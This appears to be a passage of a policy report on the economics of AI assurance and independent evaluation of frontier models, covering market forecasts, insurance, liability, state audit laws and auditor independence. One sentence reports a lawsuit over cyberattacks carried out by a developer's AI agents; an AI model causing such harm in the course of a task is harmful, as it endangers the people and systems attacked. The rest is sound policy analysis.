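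DSIT also estimates that buyers could spend between £1.08 billion and £5.05 billion more than suppliers now earn. The range is wide, and potential spending is a poor guide to actual spending. Frontier Economics attributes the shortfall to four barriers: buyers and sellers lack information, some benefits go to people who don't pay, the future of the AI market is uncertain, and companies fail to coordinate. Most of these are also reasons in economic theory to doubt that the market can sustain itself.

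### Why the global forecasts disagree

The Social Market Foundation's 2024 report cited a far larger figure from modelling by Juniper Ventures, an investment firm, in which the global market for AI assurance technology grows from $1.6 billion in 2023 to $276 billion in 2030. The market would have to more than double every year, on average, to grow that much.

The forecast is hard to reconcile with the British estimate. The forecast's average growth rate implies a world market of about $3.3 billion in 2024. The British estimate for that year, £1.01 billion (about $1.3 billion), would give the UK alone around two-fifths of that market. The most likely explanation is that the two studies measured different things.

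Juniper Ventures' global forecast covers software, hardware and services that help organisations manage risks from AI. The Social Market Foundation's examples include firewalls for AI systems, tamper-proof enclosures for computer chips, watermarks and tools for moderating AI-generated content. Some of these technologies do not exist yet, whereas DSIT's UK estimate covers firms that already sell products or services, including advice and training. Neither figure gives a separate amount for the fees that outside evaluators could earn.

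Forecasts for AI security alone are smaller and also disagree. Gartner (2026), a research company, expects the market for securing AI to grow by 68.7% to almost $4.8 billion in 2027 (implying about $2.8 billion in 2026) and to reach almost $7.7 billion in 2028. ISE Magazine's *New Report Projects $8 Billion Opportunity for AI Systems Security by 2030* describes a forecast by Dell'Oro Group, another research company, in which the market starts from virtually nothing and takes until 2030 to reach a similar size. Dell'Oro's category includes tools that monitor and control AI systems while they run. A business can protect its system with such a tool without learning whether the system was safe to begin with.

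| Source | What it covers | Starting size | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSIT | AI assurance supplied in the UK, including advice | £1.01 billion GVA, 2024 | £6.53 billion GVA, 2035 |
| UK government | The same, if barriers to AI adoption fall | £1.01 billion GVA, 2024 | £18.8 billion GVA, 2035 |
| Social Market Foundation | Global technology for managing AI risks | $1.6 billion, 2023 | $276 billion, 2030 |
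| Gartner | Securing AI | About $2.8 billion, 2026 | $7.7 billion, 2028 |
| ISE Magazine, on Dell'Oro | AI systems security | Near zero | Nearly $8 billion, 2030 |

The same product can fall under several of these totals, so adding them could count it more than once. DSIT has commissioned a separate *AI and software cyber security market analysis*, whose suppliers may overlap with the 524 assurance firms. Comparing the totals is also risky. Karner and colleagues give the $276 billion and £1.01 billion figures in successive sentences, and a reader could easily mistake one for a share of the other.

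### Many enterprise buyers and few frontier developers

Almost any organisation that uses AI for important decisions could buy enterprise assurance. DSIT found that the specialists' main customers are in financial services, life sciences and pharmaceuticals, where companies are already used to outside checks. In Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, describes more unusual work for other customers, testing a navigation assistant that might distract drivers and an AI agent that decides whether an insurance customer's appeal is valid.

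Frontier assessment has only a handful of possible buyers. If six developers each bought two $20 million evaluations a year, they would spend $240 million, about 29 times METR's total expenses in 2024, so a few buyers could in principle support a substantial industry. But if one developer stopped buying, evaluators would lose a sixth of their income and could not replace it by finding another frontier developer. An enterprise evaluator with 300 similarly sized customers would lose about 0.3% of its income if one left.

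Frontier auditing, as Brundage and colleagues define it, depends on a developer's non-public information, whereas an enterprise evaluator mostly needs to know who uses the product and what happens when it makes a mistake. Fathom's *The Missing Layer* adds that frontier developers often cannot see how their customers use their models. Even a thorough evaluation of a model will therefore leave some questions unanswered about a product built on it.

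The Partnership on AI wants a larger private market for assurance and considers assurance most important for complete systems in use. It also wants public AI safety institutes to play an important part in assessing frontier systems, and asks governments to support them in this work.

### Whether enterprise revenue can support frontier work

Enterprise customers could help sustain frontier evaluation even if they don't buy it themselves. Their fees could pay for staff and methods that are useful for both enterprise and frontier work, or produce profits that an evaluator spends on frontier assessments.

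A large consulting company that employs safety evaluation specialists can keep them busy with other clients when no frontier developer needs them. Deloitte, for example, bought Gryphon Scientific, which the Social Market Foundation reports had worked with OpenAI and Anthropic on evaluations of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. However, the Foundation also expects companies like Deloitte to avoid many risky investments in assurance technology because their ordinary business is more reliable. The purchase shows that Deloitte wanted Gryphon's expertise, but it does not show that fees from enterprise clients now pay for evaluations of weapons risks.

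Some technical skills transfer well from testing specialized AI products to testing frontier models. Shea Brown, who runs the assurance company BABL AI, told Fathom that agents are the hardest systems to test because they can encounter so many situations. An engineer who learns to build realistic test environments for an AI agent used in insurance, and to check a long series of its actions, could use much of that skill on a frontier model. Subject knowledge transfers less well, since expertise in distracted driving does not qualify someone to judge whether a model would help a person make a pathogen.

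Public-sector participants told Karner and colleagues that some assurance providers concentrate on frontier AI, while defence and security organisations need to check a wider range of systems. An evaluator serving both markets would therefore need some separate teams. Enterprise work could probably fund shared engineers and software, but is much less likely to fund specialists in catastrophic risks.

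Most specialist firms don't sell enough to subsidize safety evaluation from their other work. METR spent about $8.2 million in 2024. A company with a 15% profit margin would need about $55 million in enterprise sales to cover that from profits, leaving nothing for its owners. The average British specialist contributes about £4.3 million in gross value added (GVA), most of which probably goes on wages. A large consultancy or a successful software company could afford the subsidy, but its competitors could spend the same money on growth or lower prices.

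A company might still do frontier work at a loss because it attracts enterprise customers. Non-profits have a more direct reason, which is their mission, and Epoch AI already aims to spend what it earns from commercial partners on its own. But organizations usually cut loss-making work first when sales fall, so a frontier team funded this way would be vulnerable in a downturn. Enterprise revenue also doesn't enable an evaluator to compel a frontier developer to grant access to its models.

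### What buyers and sellers say limits demand

The studies of demand mostly asked people who sell assurance, use it or want more of it. They are more useful for explaining why customers hesitate than for estimating how much they would spend.

DSIT had the largest sample, surveying 1,347 business leaders in seven industries, interviewing 30 more, and holding focus groups with 35 members of the public. Only 44% of the business leaders surveyed felt comfortable demonstrating that their AI systems complied with existing UK regulations, and limited understanding of assurance was among the main reasons. This could mean that many companies would buy help if they understood assurance better, or that they do not yet feel much pressure to prove compliance.

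The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), a group of UK regulators, interviewed assurance providers in 2023–24. Many said reputation was their customers' main reason for buying, although foreign regulation was becoming more important (DRCF, *Ensuring Trustworthy AI*, 2024). A company worried about its reputation has reason to check whether its chatbot might insult customers, but less reason to pay for research into a rare danger that the public would not associate with its product.

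The Partnership on AI attributes low demand to unclear regulatory expectations and limited awareness, among other causes. Its analysis draws on a 2025 workshop, according to *What It Will Take to Fix the AI Assurance Market* (Wahl, 2026). Wahl works for Armilla, an AI insurance company that took part in the workshop. The Partnership also reports that customers request monitoring after deployment less than any other service, even though it considers such monitoring essential. This hurts evaluators, because monitoring could give them regular income that a single check before launch does not.

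Karner and colleagues studied AI assurance in defence, national security and policing for the Alan Turing Institute, with support from Imperial College London. They reviewed public documents and conducted 15 interviews with government representatives and industry providers between August and October 2025. Buyers struggled to judge the quality of providers or even to understand what "assurance" meant, and some assumed that any system they bought had already been checked. Slow procurement added to these problems, and one interviewee said that the government would get one model a decade if it bought them the way it buys tanks.

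Their findings also suggest that sophisticated users of AI do not always become customers for assurance. British security organisations adopted AI early, when few outside companies could check it, so they built their own assurance teams. They still do most of the work internally and buy tools only for specialised tasks. Police forces have less expertise and have paid for more outside testing, including the National Physical Laboratory's tests of live facial recognition. The laboratory hired a private company for part of that work. If other industries follow the same pattern, some of the best-informed buyers will leave the market as they gain experience.

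Karner and colleagues found that short contracts discourage companies from developing services for defence. A small company may not survive if a pilot project does not lead to a larger one, and it may have to give up the rights to a tool it has built. Staff also need security clearance for some of the work. These problems are worse in defence than elsewhere, so 15 interviews in that sector are weak evidence about demand from banks or hospitals.

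Fathom, an American non-profit, campaigns for independent verification organisations, private bodies that would test AI systems against criteria that governments set. It interviewed evaluators and businesses that use AI, but its two articles quote only six people in total and don't give the number of interviews. In *The Missing Layer*, Fathom concludes that evaluators can't expand because demand is "episodic, unstandardized" and hard to build a business around. Girish Nadkarni, the chief AI officer of the Mount Sinai hospital system, told Fathom that using outside auditors would be unworkable for every application but was becoming almost standard for high-risk decisions.

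Nadkarni's distinction matters for the market forecasts because spending on assurance could grow much more slowly than the use of AI if companies pay for outside checks on only their riskiest applications. For example, a hospital might adopt 50 AI tools but commission independent evaluations of only three.

Chowdhury, one of the evaluators Fathom interviewed, said that she has to help every client define good performance because clear standards do not exist. This makes an evaluation more relevant, but the evaluator has to start again with each customer. Brown, another interviewee, said that clients cannot tell which evaluators are competent. Large companies therefore tend to call one of a few well-known names, which makes it hard for new firms to establish themselves. Common standards would reduce the costs these problems create, but they would also make evaluations easier to compare on price.

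### Investment in evaluation and AI security companies

Investors are more optimistic than many of the people interviewed. Vals AI, which tests AI models on professional tasks, raised $40 million and has grown from eight employees to about 30. The hiring adds evaluation capacity, but a company with that much money could employ a substantial team without having many customers. The $40 million would cover METR's 2024 spending for almost five years.

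Sales are better evidence of demand than investment because a customer has decided that the service is worth its price. An investor only has to believe that future customers will think so, or that a larger company will buy the business. Private companies often announce funding rounds but seldom publish their revenue, so the industry can look healthier than its sales justify. ISE Magazine counts nearly 60 vendors in AI security, but that count doesn't show how much any of them earns.

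The British evidence on investment is mixed. In 2024 DSIT cited high levels of venture capital as a strength of the UK market and found signs of growth at 80% of British assurance specialists. A year later the UK government said market incentives to invest in new assurance methods were weak. Both could be true, because investors can profit from software that thousands of businesses buy, while research into better tests for dangerous models may have few customers and produce results that competitors can copy.

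A company funded by venture capital could later use its engineers and tools on frontier models, but its investors would expect it to work wherever revenue grows fastest, which is probably enterprise assurance. Repeat purchases by frontier developers, at prices that cover the evaluator's full costs, would be much stronger evidence than venture funding that the frontier market can support itself.

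## Demand from procurement, insurers and law

Frontier developers voluntarily buy few evaluations, and their customers can rarely commission one. Government purchasers, insurers, courts and legislators can change that, because each can make a company worse off for lacking an assessment. But several steps must all succeed before their concern leads to payment for an evaluator.

### Purchasing rules

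A purchasing rule works when the buyer rejects any product that lacks the required evidence. Suppose a health department wants an AI system that summarises patient records. In its invitation to bidders, the department names a standard, specifies who may assess products against it and sets a deadline for the assessment report. Each bidder hires an assessor and adds the fee to its price. The department rejects bidders without a report and asks for a new report when the contract is up for renewal. The American government has long bought cloud computing in roughly this way under its FedRAMP security programme, in which suppliers hire and pay accredited assessors.

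Brundage and colleagues recommend similar requirements for frontier AI, with the strictest in areas such as health and defence. Hiroki Hibuka, a former Japanese policymaker, also favoured public purchasing on a panel covered in Digital Watch's *Who Watches the Watchers Building Trust in AI Governance* (2026). He argued that executives are unlikely to seek verification without a clear economic benefit, which a government contract could provide.

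The size of the contract limits what a bidder will spend on an assessment. A company with a 30% chance of winning a contract that would earn it $20 million in profit has an expected gain of $6 million, so it would pay at most that much for a compulsory assessment. That is ample for testing a hospital product but less than a third of the $20 million price of the frontier evaluation in the earlier example. Government business alone would give a developer reason to buy a frontier evaluation only if several agencies accepted the same report.

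The process can fail at the start if the buyer doesn't know what to ask for, as Karner and colleagues found with some of the British buyers they studied. A buyer may also accept the bidder's own statement instead of an independent report. An agency that badly wants a particular model has little leverage over its developer. If only three companies can supply what the agency needs and none has a report, it will probably drop the requirement.

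### Insurance

An insurer that covers losses from AI errors has to estimate how likely those losses are and how large they would be. It can require an assessment before it sells a policy, or charge less to companies that have been assessed. If a business would pay $1 million a year for cover without an assessment and $600,000 with one, it should be willing to pay up to $400,000 a year for the assessment. The insurer also has a reason to care about the assessment's quality that a developer may lack, because the insurer pays the claim if the assessor misses a serious problem.

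A few such policies are already on sale. Armilla sells cover that depends on its own assessment of the customer's AI model. Since 2018, Munich Re, which mainly insures other insurers, has offered cover against AI systems performing worse than promised, after a technical examination. The AI Underwriting Company combines insurance for AI agents with audits against a standard it developed. These policies suit enterprise products, whose errors are frequent enough to measure. But when the insurer does its own evaluation, the policy creates no paid work for an independent evaluator.

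Shana Mansbach of Fathom told the Digital Watch panel that insurers were refusing to cover products that use AI, and that access to insurance would therefore be a strong reason to seek verification. The moderator, Gregory Allen, compared this with aerospace, where he said companies need AS9100 quality certification to get insurance. Mansbach's claim is weak evidence of how many insurers have refused, because it was a general remark on a panel and Fathom campaigns for verification, but insurers do have good reasons to be cautious.

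Insurers have little data on past losses from AI. A car insurer can study millions of accidents, whereas AI companies replace their models before many claims accumulate. If an insurer cannot tell whether a $100 million loss has a 0.1% or a 1% chance of happening in a year, the premium needed to cover expected claims could be between $100,000 and $1 million. Evaluations could partly make up for the missing history, but insurers would need the same missing data to establish how well evaluation results predict losses.

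Correlated losses are a harder problem. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 businesses for $1 million each, and each has a 1% chance of making a full claim in a given year. The insurer expects to pay $10 million. If the failures are independent, the standard deviation of the number of claims is √(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 3.1, so the total will rarely exceed $20 million. If all the businesses depend on the same model and one flaw would trigger every claim, there is a 1% chance that the insurer will owe $1 billion. The expected cost is still $10 million, but the insurer needs far more capital and will charge more, limit its cover or refuse to insure them.

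Assessing each customer's product would tell an insurer little about a flaw in the model those products share. The insurer would want the model itself examined, but that requires the cooperation of the developer, which may not be the insurer's customer. Insurers are therefore more likely to pay for checks on individual products than for frontier evaluation, even where the frontier model is the larger source of risk.

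Insurers can also exclude AI from their ordinary policies. An insurer that doesn't cover AI failures has no reason to ask whether a system is safe, although businesses that lose their cover may look for a separate AI policy that requires an assessment. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments decide quickly on insurers' requests to exclude AI risks, and that they require frontier developers to carry explicit cover for these risks when selling to the public sector. The requirement would give developers a reason to insure even against losses they could never pay themselves. Private insurers are still unlikely to cover the largest catastrophes in full, so some proposals make government the insurer of last resort.

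### Liability

Liability rules create demand for safety assessments because a court may accept a favourable one as evidence of reasonable care. A company's lawyers may therefore advise it to buy an assessment before anyone sues.

How much a company will pay for an assessment depends on how much weight courts give it. Under California's law on independent verification organisations, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an audit performed to a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". Connecticut offers verified companies "evidentiary support" in civil cases, according to Kalkar and colleagues. Fathom wants a rebuttable presumption, under which the court would assume a verified company had met a heightened standard of care unless the claimant proved otherwise.

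Suppose a developer thinks it has a 5% chance of facing a $500 million claim and a 40% chance of losing if it does. Its expected loss is $10 million. Evidence that reduced its chance of losing to 35% would save it $1.25 million on average, while a presumption that reduced the chance to 15% would save it $6.25 million. If an assessment cost $3 million, the developer would buy it only under the presumption. But a strong presumption would also make a careless assessment valuable to the developer and make it harder for people harmed by an AI system to win compensation.

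An assessment can also hurt the developer. If the evaluator reports a danger and the developer doesn't fix it, a claimant can use the report as evidence that the developer knew about it. A cautious lawyer might therefore recommend a narrow assessment or none at all, unless skipping one would also look careless.

Courts may take a long time to settle these questions. Stein and Harris (2025), in *California Governor's Report Sidesteps AI Liability*, warned that waiting for AI cases could take from a few years to a decade or more. They criticised an expert report for leaving out liability. The report was written for Governor Gavin Newsom, who had vetoed SB 1047, a 2024 bill that would have made developers liable for mass casualties or damage above $500 million. In November 2026, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over cyberattacks by its agents, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts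 an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. A large judgment would give other developers' lawyers a figure to use when estimating liability, while a settlement might leave the standard of care as vague as before.

### Private verifiers with public licences

Purchasing rules, insurance policies and liability laws all need some way to identify a competent evaluator. One option, which Fathom campaigns for, is to license or designate private bodies as independent verification organisations (IVOs). The government would decide which outcomes it wants, such as child safety or the ability to control a system, and competing IVOs would develop the tests. Mansbach argued at the Digital Watch panel that governments lack the speed and technical expertise to do all this themselves, and that competition would encourage IVOs to improve their tests. But competition for customers could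 also reward lenient IVOs, so the model depends on a regulator that notices poor work and withdraws licences.

Kalkar and colleagues describe how an assessment might proceed. The IVO would write a plan stating its question, the version of the system, the methods and the evidence it needed. A public oversight body would check that the requests for information were proportionate, and an arbitrator would settle disputes with the company. After the IVO reported, the company could correct problems and have the system retested, or contest the findings before a panel of other IVOs. The public would receive a short statement of the result and its limits, while the company and the oversight body received the full report.

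An IVO could also conclude that it had too little evidence to reach a finding, which would stop companies from improving their results by withholding information. Few companies would voluntarily pay for such a report, so the rule suits mandatory assessments better.

Licences should still help voluntary buyers, who complain that they can't tell good evaluators from bad ones. But a licence only lets an evaluator compete for work, and demand for that work has to come from another source. Kalkar and colleagues cite a survey by Smith, McKenzie and Jones in which respondents found IVOs useful mainly for high-risk uses of AI, so even a trusted licence may not create demand across the whole market.

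### Which laws oblige anyone to buy

Recent American laws and bills differ greatly in how they affect evaluators' income. The table covers the main ones and two voluntary commitments. Its entries for Connecticut, Virginia, Ohio and the federal proposals are based on work by Kalkar and colleagues.

| Measure | Status in late 2026 | Does it oblige anyone to buy? |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted July 2026 | Yes, large frontier developers, every year from 2028 |
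| California SB 813 | Enacted September 2026 | No, it provides for designating IVOs |
| California AB 1405 | Enacted September 2026 | No, it registers AI auditors |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Enacted May 2026 | No, it sets up a pilot with up to five IVOs |
| Virginia HB 797 | Enacted April 2026 | No, it commissions a study |
| Ohio HB 628 | Introduced December 2025 | No, it would create a voluntary licence |
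| FRONTIER AI Act | Introduced in Congress July 2026 | Yes, very large frontier developers, every six months |
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft June 2026 | It outlines audits of frontier models twice a year |
| EU Code of Practice | In use | Signatories only, with exceptions |
| White House Accord | Signed September 2026 | No, the promise is voluntary |

Illinois is the only state to have created guaranteed buyers for independent audits. Its law covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, with their affiliates, earned over $500 million in the previous year. California and New York use similar thresholds (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026), but neither requires independent audits (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

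The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires developers to buy an audit that is narrower than a safety evaluation. The auditor checks whether the developer complied with the Act and examines its internal controls. The developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. The framework must describe the developer's approach to using third parties to assess those risks, but the Act does not separately require third-party testing of models. An auditor could therefore complete the work by reading documents and interviewing staff. If a developer's framework promised outside testing, the auditor would have to check that it took place, so the Act may indirectly create some demand for evaluation.

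The Act also leaves open who will do the audits. Malackowski and Malackowski (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, point out that it requires auditors to be technically competent but creates no licence, registry or disciplinary board. They think accounting firms can audit a company against a framework but would have to add expertise in frontier models, while evaluation laboratories have that expertise but usually test models instead of checking compliance. They founded an AI assurance company and would benefit if AI auditing became a profession, but their description of the gap is accurate.

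The Act prohibits evaluators and developers from having a "financial interest" in each other, but does not define the term. It expressly allows the developer to pay the auditor as long as the fee does not depend on the result. The suggestion that the Act forbids evaluators from having research relationships with developers therefore goes too far. It is unclear, however, whether free computing would count as a financial interest, and a strict interpretation could exclude some of the most experienced evaluators.

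The penalties are also small. The maximum penalty for failing to have an audit is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. If an audit cost $3 million, a developer that considered only these sums would save $2 million by skipping the first audit and paying the maximum penalty. A large company would probably comply anyway to avoid bad publicity and a lawsuit from the attorney general.

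California has twice considered requiring audits and decided against it. SB 1047 would have required annual third-party audits from January 2026, according to LegiPlex, but Governor Newsom vetoed it. An earlier version of SB 53, the state's 2025 law on frontier AI, would have required audits from 2030, but legislators removed the requirement to address opposition, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

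The two laws of September 2026 regulate sellers of assurance instead. SB 813 gives a state agency until January 2028 to set criteria for IVOs, and explicitly does not require anyone to use an IVO to develop or operate an AI system. AB 1405 requires AI auditors to register by 2029. Newsom then ordered the agency to publish the IVO criteria by May 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*. California may therefore have designated verifiers well before anyone is required to hire them.

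That could change if legislators follow the advice Newsom requested. The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond* (November 16), recommends that developers meet state safety standards and undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, according to Random Length News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). The state would license the verifiers and might also assign them to developers. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* notes that the recommendations are not binding without legislation, and lawmakers could not introduce bills until they returned on December 7. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised quick action on incident reporting and shutdown powers, but the statement CalMatters quotes does not mention compulsory testing.

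Congress could create a larger market than any state. The FRONTIER AI Act would require IVOs licensed through the Department of Commerce to verify every six months that developers are reducing catastrophic risks. Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* reports that the Republican Jay Obernolte backs the bill and that the Democrat Ted Lieu called for a committee vote in September. The separate Great American AI Act, which Obernolte helped to draft, would override some state AI laws and protect IVOs from most lawsuits. That protection might attract more evaluators, but it would also give them less reason to be careful.

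The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is voluntary, but developers can sign it to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Signatories whose models could pose systemic risks agree to have qualified independent evaluators test them, with two main exceptions. The first covers models that are at least as safe as a comparable model that has already been through the process. The second covers developers that searched early for a qualified evaluator and could not find one. Because of this second exception, a shortage of evaluators would reduce demand for their work, which might otherwise have drawn more evaluators into the market.

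The White House Accord, which President Trump and six technology companies signed, is weaker still. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It has already brought evaluators some work at OpenAI, but a company could dismiss its auditor without breaking any law.

### What a mandate could be worth

If a law required ten developers to buy two assessments a year at $3 million each, evaluators would earn $60 million a year, about seven times what METR spent in 2024. Each developer would pay $6 million a year, which is 1.2% of revenue for a company just above the Illinois threshold of $500 million and a much smaller share for the largest developers.

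| Scenario | Developers | Assessments a year | Price ($ million) | Total revenue ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 10 | 2 | 3 | 60 |
| Fewer developers | 5 | 2 | 3 | 30 |
| More developers | 20 | 2 | 3 | 120 |
| Annual assessment | 10 | 1 | 3 | 30 |
| Quarterly assessment | 10 | 4 | 3 | 120 |
| Review of documents | 10 | 2 | 0.5 | 10 |
| Deep evaluation | 10 | 2 | 20 | 400 |
| Annual review of documents | 10 | 1 | 0.5 | 5 |

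Legislators control the first two numbers fairly directly. When they narrowed California's SB 53, for example, they raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, which can only reduce the number of companies the law covers. The price varies most, because an assessment could be anything from a review of documents to months of testing. The work a law requires of assessors may therefore matter more to evaluators than the number of developers it covers. An annual compliance audit like the one in Illinois could bring in as little as $5 million a year if auditors did it cheaply.

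More laws would not necessarily multiply the revenue. Illinois will accept compliance with a federal law if that law requires equivalent or stricter independent audits, and SB 813 directs California's agency to accept suitable reports that companies obtained for other purposes. This is sensible, since repeating the same audit for several governments would waste scarce staff. As a result, though, ten developers covered by both Illinois and federal law might still buy only 20 assessments a year between them.

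The number of evaluators that $60 million can support depends on their fixed costs. Suppose each evaluator needs $5 million a year for permanent staff, secure premises and research before it assesses anyone, and each assessment costs another $1.5 million. At $3 million each, the 20 assessments would leave $30 million to cover fixed costs, enough for six evaluators. If developers bargained the price down by a third, to $2 million, only $10 million would remain, enough for two.

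Developers would have considerable bargaining power in such a small market. If six evaluators shared the work equally, each would do about 3.3 assessments a year, and an evaluator that lost one developer's two assessments would lose 60% of its income. The law would require the developer to hire a replacement, but it wouldn't protect the evaluator that lost the work. Long contracts would make an evaluator's income more predictable but could make the evaluator more dependent on one client.

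At first, evaluators might have the bargaining power. Apollo Research's agreement to work at OpenAI involves up to 24 person-months of specialist labour. Twenty assessments of that size each year would need 40 people working full time. That is a small workforce, but the pool of experts is also small, and developers compete to hire from it. If a mandate took effect before evaluators had trained more staff, prices would probably rise and some developers might struggle to find a qualified assessor. The higher fees should then attract new evaluators, unless uncertainty about the law discouraged them from investing.

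### Stable demand or cheap compliance

Supporters of mandates argue that evaluators need predictable income to keep skilled teams together. A legal duty to undergo assessment would apply even when a developer was short of money or disliked its last report. It would also stop careless developers from saving money by avoiding assessment. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California legislator who wrote AB 1405, worries that companies will otherwise test their models for show, and told Jefferson Public Radio that strong legal requirements can prevent this.

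However, the income would depend on the law remaining in force. Illinois passed its Act despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state regulation of AI developers, and Congress could override it. An evaluator that hires now for audits beginning in 2028 is taking that risk. Multi-year contracts or an early federal mandate would reduce the risk, which would grow with further disputes between the states and Washington.

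Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, has a different objection. He and his colleagues concluded that organisations tend to do the minimum when they undergo an assessment only to satisfy the law. He told Jefferson Public Radio that this makes it harder for assessors to get the support they need for deeper changes. A developer that only needs a certificate may have its lawyers deal with the evaluator instead of giving its staff time to help look for problems.

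The Illinois Act shows why this is a serious objection to a vague mandate. Its main test is whether the developer has "substantially complied", and the developer's own framework sets much of what it must comply with, so a developer could make the audit easier by promising less. Even if both parties were honest, the auditor who accepted the narrowest interpretation of the law could offer the lowest price. Conflicts of interest would add to the pressure towards lenient audits.

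A company that only wants to comply with a mandate can choose a cheap evaluator, but so can a company that volunteers for assessment only to get good publicity. Mandates can also include rules that make poor work harder to hide. Illinois requires auditors to explain their methods, list the staff involved and have the lead auditor sign the results. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists argues that evaluators should share their results so that others can judge their quality. A legislature could go further by requiring tests of the models themselves, setting a minimum level of access for evaluators and updating the standard as methods improve. These requirements would raise the price of evaluation but give evaluators a reason to compete on skill.

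Someone in government would still have to read the reports critically. Under the Illinois Act, developers send the state a redacted copy, and the state's right to request access is also subject to redactions. California's November report recommends giving regulators the unredacted findings, according to UA.News. Regulators could then compare evaluators' work and reject audits that missed obvious problems.

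## Whether an evaluator can be independent of whoever pays it

Illinois will require audits of frontier developers but will let each developer pay its own auditor. Such contracts are common in other industries, but they raise the worry that an evaluator will go easy on a client it wants to keep. Money is only one source of influence. A developer that chooses its evaluator can choose a lenient one even if somebody else pays. The developer also controls access, which determines what the evaluator can find. If the evaluator needs permission to publish, it may reach an honest conclusion that nobody outside the company reads. Researchers may also judge a developer kindly because they used to work there, hope to work there, or live with someone who works there.

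An evaluator can be independent in some of these respects and not in others. METR took no payment from OpenAI for investigating the attack on Hugging Face, according to CNBC (2026), so OpenAI had no financial leverage over it. But OpenAI controlled how long the investigators had on its premises. They got two days at first and six in the end, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material to review that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered less reliable than human researchers.

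### What repeat business is worth

Suppose an evaluator finds a serious problem in a client's model. If it reports the problem candidly, the client will hire someone else next time and the evaluator will lose $10 million in future fees. If it plays the problem down, it keeps the client, but there is a 20% chance that its leniency will come to light. Leniency is profitable if the fees at stake, F, are greater than the chance of exposure, q, multiplied by the cost of exposure to the evaluator, C. The risk of exposure therefore deters leniency only if C is greater than F/q, which here is $10 million ÷ 0.2, or $50 million.

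The $50 million covers everything the evaluator would lose, including this client. If exposure cost it the same $10 million in fees, its other losses would have to exceed $40 million.

| Chance of exposure | Loss needed if $10 million in fees is at stake ($ million) | Loss needed if $2 million is at stake ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 200 | 40 |
| 20% | 50 | 10 |
| 50% | 20 | 4 |
| 80% | 12.5 | 2.5 |

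Many evaluators do not have $50 million to lose. An evaluator whose assets and future earnings total $5 million would profit from leniency even if its leniency were certain to be exposed. This is Shavell's problem of the company too poor to pay for its accidents, applied to the evaluator instead of the developer.

An evaluator's reputation protects the public only if a regulator, insurer or large customer refuses to accept reports from evaluators with bad records. The usual defence of developer-pays contracts is that an evaluator's reputation is worth more to it than any one client, but a developer that wants an easy assessment has no reason to avoid an evaluator known for leniency.

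An evaluator that is lenient on frontier models probably runs little risk of exposure. The disasters it looks for are rare, so its report will usually seem correct, and outsiders cannot check the report against confidential evidence. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that true independence means an auditor need not fear losing business over an unfavourable report. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, warned that without government oversight evaluators could start "rubber-stamping" to please the developers they depend on. Fathom's proposal for licensed verifiers would face the same problem if developers could choose among them.

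An evaluator can favour the client that pays it without lying. Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore argued in *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (2002) that most bias in auditing is unconscious, because people who benefit from one conclusion tend to read ambiguous evidence in its favour. Frontier evaluations contain plenty of ambiguous evidence. Larger penalties deter deliberate leniency, but do much less to correct an evaluator that sincerely believes its client's model is safe.

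### Enron's auditor and the rating agencies

Arthur Andersen, one of the world's five largest accounting firms, audited the American energy company Enron. In 2000 Enron paid it $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services. In February 2001, senior Andersen partners discussed whether Enron was too risky to keep as a client. They noted that its fees could reach $100 million a year and decided to keep it. Andersen also took Carl Bass, an accounting specialist who had objected to some of Enron's methods, off Enron matters after Enron complained about him.

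Enron went bankrupt in December 2001 after admitting that it had overstated its profits. A jury convicted its auditor, Arthur Andersen, in 2002 of obstructing justice by destroying documents, and the firm stopped auditing public companies. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but the firm did not recover.

The case partly fits the repeat-business explanation, since Enron was a valuable client and had some say over which Andersen staff could question its accounts. But the size of Andersen's loss contradicts it. Ten years of fees at $100 million a year come to $1 billion, so under the formula, with a 20% chance of exposure, a loss of $5 billion should have been enough to deter leniency. Exposure cost Andersen far more than that, because it lost a business with revenue of about $9 billion a year.

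One explanation is that the partners who handled Enron gained much more from keeping it as a client than the firm as a whole did. They may also have underestimated the risk or believed their own judgements. A large evaluator with a valuable reputation could have the same problem, because the people making decisions about a client may not bear most of the damage from a scandal.

Andersen is also only one case. In *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?*, DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002) studied companies in financial distress and found no significant link between what a company paid its auditor for other services and whether the auditor warned that the company might fail. They suggested that the fear of lawsuits and lost reputation outweighed the fees. This is a serious argument for letting clients pay, but financial auditors work to detailed standards, and a bankruptcy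 soon shows which of them gave no warning, whereas AI evaluators have no such standards and no test as prompt.

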